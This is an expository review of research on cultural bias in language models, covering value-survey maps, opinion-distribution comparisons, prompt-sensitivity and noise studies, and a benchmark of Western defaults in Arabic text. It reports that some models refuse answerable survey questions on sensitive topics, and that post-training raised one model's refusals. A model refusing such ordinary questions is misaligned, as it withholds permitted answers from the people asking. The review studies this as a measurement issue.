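The best-known study of models' values, *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023), placed OpenAI models on the Inglehart-Welzel map alongside 107 countries and territories. A later version covers five models, from GPT-3 (2020) to GPT-4o (May 2024).

Tao and colleagues first rebuilt the map from 393,536 people's answers, collected between 2005 and 2022. The ten questions have different scales, so they standardised each answer by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the answers are. If the average on a ten-point question is 4 and the standard deviation is 3, an answer of 10 becomes +2.

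They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the ten answers that captures as much as possible of the variation between people. It then finds a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of what remains. A further step, rotation, adjusts the weights so that each sum depends mainly on a few questions. If *z* stands for a standardised answer and *w* for its weight, a person's score on one component is

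$$PC = w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + \dots + w_{10} z_{10}$$

The researchers converted the two scores to the map's usual scale with $x = 1.81\,PC_1 + 0.38$ and $y = 1.61\,PC_2 - 0.01$. A country's position is the average of its people's positions.

To place a model, Tao and colleagues told it that it was "an average human being" answering a survey, without naming a country, and asked the ten questions in English. They tried ten wordings of that instruction, except for GPT-3, which OpenAI withdrew after the first. They then standardised the model's answers with the human averages, applied the same weights and averaged the results. The model's cultural distance from a country is the length of a straight line between them:

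$$d = \sqrt{(x_{\text{model}} - x_{\text{country}})^2 + (y_{\text{model}} - y_{\text{country}})^2}$$

GPT-4o's answers were closest to those of Finland (a distance of 0.20), Andorra (0.21) and the Netherlands (0.45), and farthest from those of Jordan (4.10), Libya (4.00) and Ghana (3.95). All five models were on the self-expression side, but they differed on the traditional-secular axis. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o were more secular, GPT-4 Turbo was more traditional, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 were near the world average. Four years of development did not bring the models closer to the world as a whole, since the average distance from a country was 2.39 for GPT-3 and 2.42 for GPT-4o. Cultural prompting, which means naming a country in the prompt, reduced the average distance for every model but did not eliminate it.

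The map's two axes capture only 39% of the variation in people's answers to the ten questions, so two respondents can share a position and still give quite different answers. Some of the questions, such as those about personal happiness and signing petitions, also make little sense for a model. Its answers to these show how it completes a questionnaire in the role of an average human, but they count towards its position as much as its answers about abortion or God.

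### Comparing the spread of answers

A country's position on the map is an average, which hides how much its people disagree. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues compared whole distributions of answers in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). Their data set, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 multiple-choice questions, of which 2,203 come from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. For each question, they recorded the probability a model assigns to each option and the share of respondents in each country who chose it.

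The similarity score is one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Let $p_i$ be the share of people who choose option *i*, $q_i$ the model's probability for it, and $m_i$ the average of the two. With base-2 logarithms, the score runs from 0 to 1:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{m_i}}$$

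Suppose people split 60/40 on a yes-or-no question and the model gives 90/10. The average distribution is 75/25. The first sum is 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.75) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.25), or about 0.078. The second sum uses 0.9 and 0.1 in place of 0.6 and 0.4, and is about 0.105. The mean of the two sums is about 0.091, and its square root is about 0.30. Subtracting that from 1 gives a similarity of about 0.70. Durmus and colleagues averaged these scores over all the questions for which a country had answers.

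The score penalises overconfidence heavily. If the model had given 40/60 instead, it would have favoured the minority's answer but still had a similarity of 0.83. A country can therefore score well because its people's answers are about as evenly split as the model's probabilities, even where the model favours the minority's answer.

Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic tested one of the company's models and found that its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. But its answers could still differ greatly from those of people in the most similar countries. On two questions, for example, the model was more liberal than Americans. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, it gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans, 48.7% of Turks and 83.1% of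 Russians chose that answer in the surveys. On sex between unmarried adults, it gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%, while about 31% of both Americans and Russians chose that answer.

### What newer models answer

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They left out questions that ask respondents about themselves, such as how satisfied they are with life. They compared the models' answers with those of people in 13 countries, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the greatest possible distance). When they asked in English without naming a country, the average gap was about 0.31 for Claude and Qwen, 0.34 for GPT-5.4 and 0.36 for Gemini.

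Those gaps overstate the bias, because each model gave a single answer, which can't match a divided population. If 60% of people say yes and 40% say no, even a model that answers yes has a gap of 0.4. The comparison between countries is more informative. The models' default answers differed visibly from those of people in countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China on prominent social values, including religion.

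*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) repeated the map study with twelve models in May and July 2026. Ten answered enough questions to be placed on the map. The table gives their coordinates with a neutral prompt. Positive numbers mean self-expression on the first axis and secular-rational values on the second.

| Model | Developer based in | Self-expression | Secular-rational |
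|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | United States | 3.66 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | United States | 6.05 | −1.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | United States | 1.28 | 0.39 |
| Gemma2-2B | United States | 0.88 | 2.11 |
| Phi3-Mini | United States | 3.00 | −1.16 |
| Mistral-7B | France | 3.66 | −1.51 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | China | 2.72 | 3.77 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | China | 1.81 | 3.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | China | 3.38 | −0.60 |
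| Yi-6B | China | 3.28 | 0.53 |

All ten models are on the self-expression side, as in the earlier study, but they spread across almost six units on the vertical axis. The developer's country is a poor guide to a model's position. Qwen2.5-7B is 0.8 units from GPT-4o, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 is 2.4 units from it. The exact coordinates are not very reliable, since Nguyen and Ahmad could move one model by 2.4 units by changing only the tone of the prompt. Most of the models are also small and old.

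In September 2026, Asseri and Asseri tested JEV, a TypeSafe AI model that writes no text and only gives a probability for each answer option. Because Hofstede's constants are unknown, they compared JEV's default answers with the answers it gave when told to respond as various Americans or Saudis. On a scale from 0 (its answers as Americans) to 1 (its answers as Saudis), its default answers were at 0.08 in English and 0.06 in Arabic.

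That looks almost American, but the default was also far to the side of the line, which is only 100 points long. In English, it was about 61 points away. JEV's default is therefore much closer to its representation of an American than to its representation of a Saudi, but it doesn't closely resemble either. The test doesn't measure how accurate those representations are.

Not every study has found a Western lean. According to *Calibrated to Whom?*, *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), by Masoud and colleagues, found that GPT-4's answers to Hofstede's questions matched Chinese values better than American or Arab ones. The researchers lacked the constants in Hofstede's scoring formulas, so they compared the order of countries on each dimension rather than the distances between them, which is a much coarser test.

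### Models built in China and for the Arab world

The Chinese government requires developers to build socialist values into their models. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, tested whether Chinese models answer more like Chinese people. They gave two questionnaires to ten Chinese models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, and ten American models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. One questionnaire consisted of 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether actions such as divorce or euthanasia are justifiable. The other was the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, whose 36 statements cover care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Each model answered 20 times, and the researchers compared its average answers with those of thousands of Chinese and American participants.

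Some people give high ratings to everything, so Haslett and colleagues standardised the ratings within each person and each model before calculating how similar the patterns were. This makes their measure the same as the correlation coefficient *r*, so it shows whether a model and a person rank the same things high and low.

All 20 models answered both questionnaires more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, the correlation with Americans' answers was about 0.30 higher on average, and the difference was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. Asking in Chinese or telling the model that it was Chinese reduced this tendency only slightly.

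A few subjects account for much of the difference. Models and Americans found homosexuality and casual sex more justifiable than Chinese participants did, and found corporal punishment and claiming benefits illegally less justifiable. On the moral questionnaire, the difference came from care, which models and Americans rated much higher. The Chinese models found homosexuality slightly more justifiable than the American models did.

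But the moral questionnaire separates the two countries poorly. The average Chinese answers were slightly more similar to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's. The models leaned toward the American answers by much more than that, so the questionnaire's flaw does not fully explain their lean. Still, the comparison covered only two countries, so the result may show only that the models' answers were less like Chinese people's. A comparison that included Sweden or Brazil might have found a closer match.

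*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) tested each model in its "native" language, using statements from debates instead of a questionnaire, and scored it on Hofstede's dimensions. Qwen matched published descriptions of Chinese values on every dimension. DeepSeek scored as low as the American models on acceptance of hierarchy and had the highest indulgence score of all the models. Haslett and colleagues had found both Qwen and DeepSeek models closer to Americans, so the result for Qwen depends on the test.

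*The Alignment Veto* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence for the Arab world. It compares the answers of 26 models, five of them specialised in Arabic, with those of people in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. The 864 questions came from the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index. A model's score on a question is 1 minus the gap between its answer and the country's average answer, measured as a fraction of the scale's range. If a country averages 3 on a scale from 1 to 4 and the model answers 2, the score is 0.67.

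When Zahraei and colleagues named no nationality, most models' answers did not resemble those they gave when playing a person from any of the 16 countries. The models did worst on 29 sensitive questions, on subjects such as gender equality, domestic violence and homosexuality. Scores on these ranged from 0.73 for Palestine to 0.53 for Algeria. Always choosing the middle of the scale guarantees a score of at least 0.5, only slightly below the models' score for Algeria.

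Specialising in Arabic did not solve the problem. GPT-5 was the most accurate of all 26 models on the sensitive questions. ALLaM-7B, an Arabic model, had the largest increase in refusals, declining sensitive questions 37.6 percentage points more often than harmless ones. Nguyen and Ahmad could not place AceGPT-7B, another Arabic model, on their map because it refused to answer the question about national pride.

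### Morals drawn from the same stories

Surveys ask models for their opinions directly, which few users do. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, published in April 2026, Wu and Piper instead asked people and models for the moral of the same stories. Readers can take different lessons from one story. In the fable of the ant and the grasshopper, the hard-working ant refuses to share its food. One reader may conclude that hard work pays off, and another that those with plenty should share.

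Wu and Piper chose one novel from each of 14 countries, took its plot summary from Wikipedia and used software to translate each summary into all 14 languages. For each of the 196 resulting texts, three people who lived in a matching country and spoke the language wrote a one-sentence moral, which gave 588 human morals. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and five smaller models did the same task, with cultural prompting throughout that told them to imagine being a native speaker who grew up in the country.

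The researchers compared two morals by turning each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A similarity score of 1 means the two vectors point in exactly the same direction.

| Pairs of morals for the same story | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Two people, same language | 0.43 |
| A person and GPT-4o, same language | 0.47 |
| A person and Gemini 2.5 Flash, same language | 0.47 |
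| Two people, different languages | 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash in two languages | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o in two languages | 0.68 |

The morals that the two large models gave for stories were closer to a typical person's than the morals of two people from the same country were to each other. But the models' morals changed much less from language to language than people's did. For a Dutch detective novel, at least 12 of GPT-4o's 14 morals mentioned justice, while a Japanese reader of the same story wrote that even experienced detectives can make mistakes.

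Wu and Piper describe GPT-4o's extra similarity across languages, about 0.26, as cultural flattening, but their human results suggest that culture is only a small part of it. Morals written by people who shared a language were only about 0.01 more similar than morals written by people who did not, and one of the two reported analyses fell just short of statistical significance. Nearly all the variety among the human morals came from differences between individuals. The 0.26 is therefore far too large to consist mainly of missing cultural differences. The comparison is also between 14 different people and one model answering 14 times. The effect is still real for users, since people in all 14 countries would be getting their lessons from that one model.

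The researchers also used GPT-4o and Gemini to classify the morals by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values. The models' morals overrepresented values that were common in the human morals, such as security and benevolence, and underrepresented rarer ones, such as power and hedonism. GPT-4o found none of the ten values in 35.9% of the human morals but in only 2.6% of the models'. Since benevolence ranks high in most cultures, this pattern is evidence of blandness more than of a Western bias. The same model may show different tendencies when answering a survey about abortion than when asked for a moral.

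### Where the Western lean may come from

Researchers most often blame the training text. Haslett and colleagues cite an estimate that about half the text on the web is in English. *Towards culturally-appropriate AI for health in the majority world* cites an analysis of more than 1,800 data sets. Most came from Europe and North America, and African and South American creators accounted for under 0.2%. *Implicit bias in digital health*, published in November 2025, found that models reproduced people's attitudes to health more accurately for internet users and for countries where more people are online.

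We would expect that if models learn the values of people who write online. But the same study found that models were also more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and these groups overlap with internet users. Learning from online text also does not easily explain why one model's answers were far more permissive about unmarried sex than Americans' own answers. If models simply absorbed American opinion from American writing, their answers should reflect the conservative part of that opinion too. People who write online may be more liberal than the public, or later training may have removed the conservative answers.

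Chinese models may also have acquired American values through distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's output. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek did this with GPT models, and Haslett and colleagues suggest that a model trained this way may absorb the other model's values. This would not explain how the GPT models acquired those values. Developers keep their training data secret, so nobody outside the companies can check.

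Post-training is easier to study because researchers can test open models before and after each stage. *Value Drifts* (2025) did this and found that a model gets most of its values in the first stage, when it is trained on sample conversations. The later stage, training on judgements about which of two replies is better, changed those values little. In the widely used data sets, the better and worse replies usually express similar values, so comparing them teaches the model little about values. Training on artificial pairs with clearly opposed values did change the model's values.

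In 2023, Durmus and colleagues had similarly found, to their surprise, that the amount of training on human feedback had no strong effect on whose opinions their model resembled. Most of the people who gave the feedback were North American, so this result counts against the popular explanation that such feedback makes a model's values more Western. The sample conversations are a more likely cause, although *Value Drifts* traced how values change in training and did not test whether they become more Western.

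Post-training also shifts different models in different directions. *Whose Norms?* (2026) tested whether models side with a culture's norms or with an individual's preferences when the two conflict. Post-training moved Llama, and to a lesser extent Qwen, towards individual preferences, but moved DeepSeek and Mistral towards norms.

Post-training can also change which values a model will state at all. Zahraei and colleagues followed the 32-billion-parameter OLMo through three stages of post-training. Its refusals on sensitive questions rose from 9% to 19% and then 36%, while the accuracy of the answers it did give rose from 0.60 to 0.67 and then stayed there. For this model, later training mostly increased refusals, which a survey that counts only answers would not detect.

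Training models to avoid harm may itself favour some cultures. Haslett and colleagues point out that avoiding harm is close to what the moral questionnaire calls care, the dimension that Americans rated highest and Chinese participants rated only average. This would explain the result on that questionnaire, but it explains the answers about casual sex less well, unless developers' idea of harm already includes a liberal view of what people may do in private.

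Wu and Piper's results suggest that recruiting raters from more countries might not be enough to solve this problem. They asked people in all 14 language groups which of two morals they preferred for five of the stories, and collected more than 2,100 choices. When both morals were written by humans, readers slightly favoured the one from their own culture. But they consistently preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones, including those written by people from their own country. They may just have liked the polished wording, but a developer who trained a model on these choices would still be rewarding the blander moral in every language.

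## Do survey results describe the model or the way it was asked?

Anyone who surveys a model has to decide how to phrase the instruction, how to order the options and whether to accept a bare number as an answer. If these choices change a model's answers as much as nationality changes people's, we can learn little from the answers about whose values the model has. Several tests since 2025 suggest that a model's exact position on a map of values is often unreliable, but the general lean towards Western answers has held up better.

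### Stability, extrapolability and steerability

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, identified three assumptions behind survey studies of cultural alignment. Stability means a model's alignment stays the same when only the presentation of a question changes. Extrapolability means a model that matches a culture on a few issues will match it on others. Steerability means a prompt can make a model answer like people from a particular country. The researchers tested all three on five then-leading models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large.

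To test stability, the study used 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA that people in 15 countries had answered. One was "How important is religion in your life?", with options running from 1 (very important) to 4 (not at all important). The researchers reversed the order of the options, and separately had the models reply with the words of an option instead of its number. They put all answers on a scale from 0 to 1, on which the standard deviation between countries was 0.114. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than that. People are also sensitive to the order of options, but the study did not measure by how much, so it doesn't show that models are more sensitive than people.

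Khan and colleagues also tested stability in a hiring task, where a model's preferences would show in its decisions. They had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters for technology jobs in two opposed styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and made 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. Models then rated the letters side by side or one at a time, on a scale of four, five or six points, in the role of a hiring manager, career coach or job applicant, and with or without giving reasons. The table shows how much each change affected the ratings, with asterisks marking effects that were statistically significant at the 5% level.

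| Dimension | Together or separately | Length of scale | Role | Reasons or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.043 | 0.069* | 0.293* | 0.178 |
| Indulgence | 0.168* | 0.088* | 0.064 | 0.487* |
| Long-term orientation | 0.053 | 0.067* | 0.367* | 0.770* |
| Masculinity | 0.076* | 0.031 | 0.088 | 0.283* |
| Power distance | 0.025 | 0.046* | 0.106 | 0.015 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.102* | 0.043* | 0.338* | 0.298 |

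The columns use different measures of effect, so the numbers are best compared within a column. Asking for reasons greatly changed the ratings for long-term orientation but hardly changed those for power distance. Some of the changes to the prompt could reasonably affect the answer, though. A hiring manager and an applicant may look for different things in a letter, and people judge options differently side by side than one at a time. No recruiters rated these letters, so we don't know whether they would have been more consistent.

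Extrapolability, the assumption that scores on a few cultural dimensions predict the rest, failed for people as well as for models. The researchers had the models answer Hofstede's survey on behalf of 65 countries and grouped the countries by their scores. Groups based on one or two of the survey's six dimensions matched groups based on all six little better than chance, and the same was true of the real countries' scores. This is a reason not to infer a model's views on religion from its views on hierarchy, but it is not a defect of models.

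In the steerability test, each model answered the 180 questions as a typical person from each country. On average, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from each other. When software tuned the prompt using half of the questions and the human answers to them, the ratio fell to 1.94. The larger ratio is hard to reconcile with the spread of 0.114 between countries, because six times that spread is about 0.7 of the whole scale, which is farther from people's answers than random guesses would usually be. But even a ratio of 1.94 would mean that a model told to answer as people from one country is farther from their answers than people from another country are.

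### Which changes matter most

The order of the options seems to affect models' answers much more than the wording of the instruction. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, gave Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models many versions of factual questions and questions about values. They measured consistency as the share of versions that received the model's most common answer. On the value questions, consistency was 0.888 when they paraphrased the instruction and only 0.328 when they shuffled the options. A model that always picks the first of four options would score 0.25 if the options rotated through every position.

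Shuffling the answer options also reduced consistency on the factual questions, to 0.485, so much of the inconsistency is a general weakness with multiple choice. Researchers can catch the error on a factual question by checking the answer key, but on a question about abortion they may interpret a preference for the first option as a moral view.

Some models also favour one end of a scale. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models a personality test that includes opposed statements, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". People who agreed with one kind of statement tended to disagree with the other (a correlation of −0.82), but models that gave high ratings to one kind tended to give high ratings to both (+0.68). The tendency to favour one end of the scale accounted for 81%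 to 90% of the differences between models, compared with 9% to 16% of those between people. It was weaker in commercial models but still present.

Meyer and colleagues tested personality and attitudes to risk, not cultural values, but a model's habit of favouring high numbers could also distort a survey of values. On the World Values Survey's questions about what is justifiable, a model with this habit would look permissive about everything. The habit can't explain the American lean that Haslett and colleagues found, because they standardised the ratings.

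*The Unsampled Truth* (Schwager, Hau and colleagues, 2026) gave personality tests to 13 small open models and found that changing the task instruction or the symbols that label the answer options usually moved the models' answers more than rewording the test statements did.

Leaving out a neutral option can create an apparent preference. Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between lives in different countries and concluded that it valued some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues later asked it whom to save for every pairing of 11 countries. It preferred some countries on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but when they added a "No preference" option, it chose that for every pair.

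That doesn't prove that GPT-4o values all lives equally, since it may have learned to choose the diplomatic answer whenever there is one. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that 24 models, when asked for their preferences, chose "equal preference" or "depends" between 48.2% and 100% of the time. When models are forced to choose, their choices are largely predictable. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a single ranking to each model's choices between pairs of outcomes, then used it to predict other choices that had been held back. The predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average across seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5. A model can therefore answer consistently in one format and still give a different impression in another.

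### A ratio of noise to signal

When Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the map study with twelve models, they also measured how much of each model's answers is noise. For seed noise, they asked each question ten times with the same prompt but a different random seed, a number that determines the chance element in a model's output. They then tried 30 versions of the instruction, combining three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen". The standard deviation of those answers is the prompt noise. The signal is the standard deviation of the different models' average answers to the question. The noise-to-signal ratio (NSR) is then

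$$\text{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

Suppose a model has seed noise of 0.4 and prompt noise of 0.9 on a question where the spread between models is 1.0. The ratio is (0.4 + 0.9) / 1.0 = 1.3. It fails the test because the combined noise is larger than the differences between models the question is supposed to detect.

The ratio could be calculated for 117 model-question pairs, and it was above 1 in 49 of them. A change of tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, more than half the distance that Tao and colleagues had found between GPT-4o and Jordan. Qwen2.5-3B moved by at most 0.11 units.

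The ratio has a weakness: it measures culture by the spread between models, not between countries. If all twelve models answered almost exactly like Swedes, the spread would be close to zero and a trace of noise would push the ratio above 1, even though the answers would clearly be closer to Sweden's than to Jordan's. The more alike the models are, the harder the test is to pass, even if they share a Western lean. A large spread between models makes it easier to pass. When asked how justifiable homosexuality is, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its original answer in 25 of the 29 other versions of the prompt, but it passed with a ratio of 0.57 because the models differed so much. To find out whether a model resembles one country more than another, researchers should compare the noise with the spread between countries, as Khan and colleagues did.

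Nguyen and Ahmad also chose a strict formula. When two sources of noise are independent, statisticians usually square them, add the squares and take the square root. In the invented example this gives √(0.16 + 0.81), or about 0.98, and the model would pass. With this less strict formula, about 37 of the study's 49 failures remain, which is still almost a third of all pairs.

Nine of the twelve models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, but small models don't account for all the failures. These nine failed in 40 of 87 pairs, and the three commercial models failed in 9 of 30. GPT-4o had six of those nine failures, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini had two. Claude had one, but the true count could be higher because Anthropic offers no way to set the seed and the study recorded Claude's seed noise as zero. The worst ratio, 5.56, may be unreliable because it comes from AceGPT-7B on abortion, where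 only 5 of the 10 repeated questions and 9 of the 30 prompt versions produced a usable answer.

A low ratio shows that a model's answers are reliable, but not that they are valid. Qwen2.5-3B passed on all ten questions, but its answers resemble no country's. They lean so far towards secular-rational values that the model falls outside the range of Nguyen and Ahmad's chart.

### Models that refuse to answer

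A model can be placed on the cultural map only if it answers all ten questions. AceGPT-7B could not be placed because it refused the question about national pride, and Llama 3.1-8B could not be placed because it refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 versions of the prompt.

There is no good way to fill the gap left by a refusal. Counting a refusal as an answer that never varies would make the most evasive model look the most reliable. For example, Nguyen and Ahmad gave AceGPT, an Arabic model, the midpoint of the scale for national pride. The model landed near countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Arab country nearby, but that position depends partly on the value they supplied.

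Dropping the questions that models refuse to answer biases the comparison with people, because models tend to refuse the questions that divide people most. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compares models with respondents to the European Social Survey. Respondents most often skipped the questions about where they stood between left and right (14.9% gave no answer) and how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment at work (13.2%). The main analysis left out both questions because at least one model refused each of them completely.

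Rewording a question to avoid a refusal can also distort the results. AceGPT had refused to answer the survey's question about the importance of God, so Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God". The median ratio for that question was 1.45 with the new wording and fell to 0.95 when they restored the original.

### One answer or a hundred

A model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the researcher has to choose how to turn those probabilities into an answer. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable word. Sampling draws a word at random according to the probabilities, so the answer can differ each time. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compared the two methods on 143 World Values Survey questions. The models either gave only a number or explained their reasoning first.

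The table shows the distance between each model's answers and those of Americans. This distance is the squared difference, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the model's average and the American average, averaged over all questions. By the same measure, the United States and Britain are 0.009 apart, and Germany and Iran are 0.069 apart.

| Model | Number only, greedy | Number only, sampled | Reasoning first, greedy | Reasoning first, sampled |
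|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

Depending on the method, the distance between Mistral's answers and Americans' answers is either much smaller than the distance between Germans' and Iranians' or almost three times as large. Sampling brought every model closer, whether or not the model explained its reasoning. Explaining its reasoning had no consistent effect, since it brought Mistral closer when Libovický used sampling but moved it further away under greedy decoding.

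Part of the gain from sampling comes simply from averaging. A country's average answer usually falls between two options, and the average of many samples can too, but greedy decoding produces a single option. Even a model that answered at random would average near the middle of the scale, where many countries' averages lie.

Libovický therefore also checked whether the same answers go together in models as in people. For example, people who want religion to play a stronger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. The distance between two countries' patterns ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. For Mistral, in the set-up that best matched American averages, the distance from the American pattern was 1.62. Its answers were right on average, but its answers to different questions were linked more rigidly than people's are.

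All four models are small and none is recent, so the numbers may not apply to current systems. But researchers face the same choice of method with any model. Most earlier studies used one to ten samples, while Libovický needed about 100 for a stable average. The usual methods may also understate alignment. Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025), in *Break the Checkbox*, also found that models matched human cultures better when they didn't have to pick from a list.

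### What survives the criticism

The Western lean does not depend on one choice of wording. Nguyen and Ahmad could place ten models, all on the self-expression side, and the models' average position was only 0.39 units from the one Tao and colleagues found for OpenAI's models. The friendly and combative tones generally pushed the models further towards self-expression and secular values. Tone affected Mistral most, but it started 3.66 units into the self-expression side, so even a move of 2.4 units in the opposite direction would have left it on that side.

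Averaging over models and prompts removes random noise but not an error that all the measurements share. Here every model answered the same ten questions in English. Nguyen and Ahmad suspect that the lean comes at least partly from the survey as researchers give it to models, and not only from the training data. However, Haslett and colleagues found an American lean with different questions, asked in Chinese as well as English, and Durmus and colleagues found a Western lean in the probabilities a model gave each option. A flaw in one questionnaire is unlikely to have produced all three results.

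Rankings of models may also be more reliable than exact scores. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 224 scenarios, each with two defensible choices, one of them more secular or more favourable to personal freedom and equality. The models made that choice 57.3% of the time when acting for a user and 79.7% when judging somebody else's behaviour. Their ranking was still more stable across roles and subjects than chance would produce. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role, but models in the middle moved a lot. T-Lite, a Russian model, went from 19th to 4th on one axis.

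The order of the choices could also explain the stable ranking. Didenko and colleagues always presented the two choices in the same order, and the more secular or liberal one came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where an automatic check could identify it. A model that tended to pick the second option would therefore rank high in every role. A small pilot found no substantial effect of order, but its surviving records don't give the number of scenarios or the size of the effect.

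Scenarios seem less sensitive to wording than questionnaires. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) rewrote its prompts in five ways. The standard deviation of the scores was 9.3% of their average on a values questionnaire but 2.5% on decisions in scenarios.

### What a survey test should report

Researchers should report a range of positions instead of a single point, along with the details others need to repeat the test, including the exact model version, the date, the full prompt and the decoding method. They should keep the survey's original wording, but also reverse the options and try at least one other tone. They should choose these variations before seeing any results. Otherwise, they could publish only the version that suits their argument. Khan and colleagues recommend registering the plan in advance, as many social scientists do.

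The number of samples and the number of refusals on each question also matter. If the survey has no neutral option, the researchers should show what happens when they add one. They should also explain how they turned answers into coordinates, because different methods can place the same answers in different positions. Tao and colleagues calculated a separate weight for each answer, whereas *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) weighted the components of each axis equally.

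Finally, readers need to know how large the noise is compared with the differences between countries. On Tao and colleagues' map, GPT-4o was only 0.01 units closer to Finland than to Andorra, but about four units from Jordan. If rewording the prompt moved the model by even half a unit, we couldn't tell whether it was closer to Finland or Andorra, but it would still be far from Jordan.

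## What cultural bias appears in the text that models write?

Users ask models for stories, speeches and descriptions of countries more often than they ask whether divorce is justifiable. Cultural bias can enter such text in four ways. If a user asks in Arabic for a story about a family dinner, without naming a culture, and the model writes about a family having lasagne and wine, it has applied a Western default. If the user says that the family is Egyptian and the model makes them poor and old-fashioned, it is stereotyping. If fifty such requests produce fifty families eating the same dish, the model has reduced a varied culture to one image. A story can also have the wrong emphasis, such as dwelling on the pyramids when an Egyptian would have written about something else.

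Each of these faults needs its own test, because a model can avoid one by committing another. For example, a model that puts pyramids into every Egyptian story avoids the Western default but makes the flattening worse.

### Western dishes in Arabic sentences

*Having Beer after Prayer?* (Naous, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known test of the Western default. Its benchmark, CAMeL, consists of Arabic sentences from Twitter with one item removed, such as a dish, a person's name or a city. In 250 sentences the context calls for an Arab item, as when the writer boasts about their Arab cooking and says what they made today. The other 378 are neutral, such as a complaint about an awful meal. The researchers also compiled 20,368 items in eight categories and, with help from native speakers, labelled each as Arab or Western.

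The test substitutes these items into the gap and compares the probabilities that a model gives them. For a sentence *t*, with *N* Arab items $a_i$ and *M* Western items $b_j$ of the same type, the bias score is

$$\text{score}(t) = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\left[P(b_j \mid t) > P(a_i \mid t)\right]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the model assigns the Western item a higher probability and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model gives *kabsa* a probability of 4%, pizza 3%, lasagne 2% and *makloube* 1%. Both Western dishes are more probable than makloube and less probable than kabsa, so the Western dish is more probable in two of the four comparisons and the score is 50%. A good model should score close to 0% on sentences that call for an Arab item.

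The models that Naous and colleagues tested mostly averaged between 40% and 60% on those sentences, about the same as on the neutral ones. The researchers concluded that the models preferred Western items. But a model that ranked the items at random would score 50%, so the result is better evidence that the models ignored the Arab context than that they favoured the West. The right score on neutral sentences is also unclear because, as the researchers point out, an Arabic speaker living abroad may want text that reflects the local culture.

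Most multilingual models scored higher than models trained only on Arabic, but the Arabic-only models also scored well above 0%. One reason may be that much Arabic text is about Western subjects. The researchers trained simple word-counting models on six collections of Arabic text and gave them the same test. Models trained on Arabic Wikipedia, which developers often treat as high-quality training text, had the most Western scores, while those trained on local news and tweets had the least Western scores.

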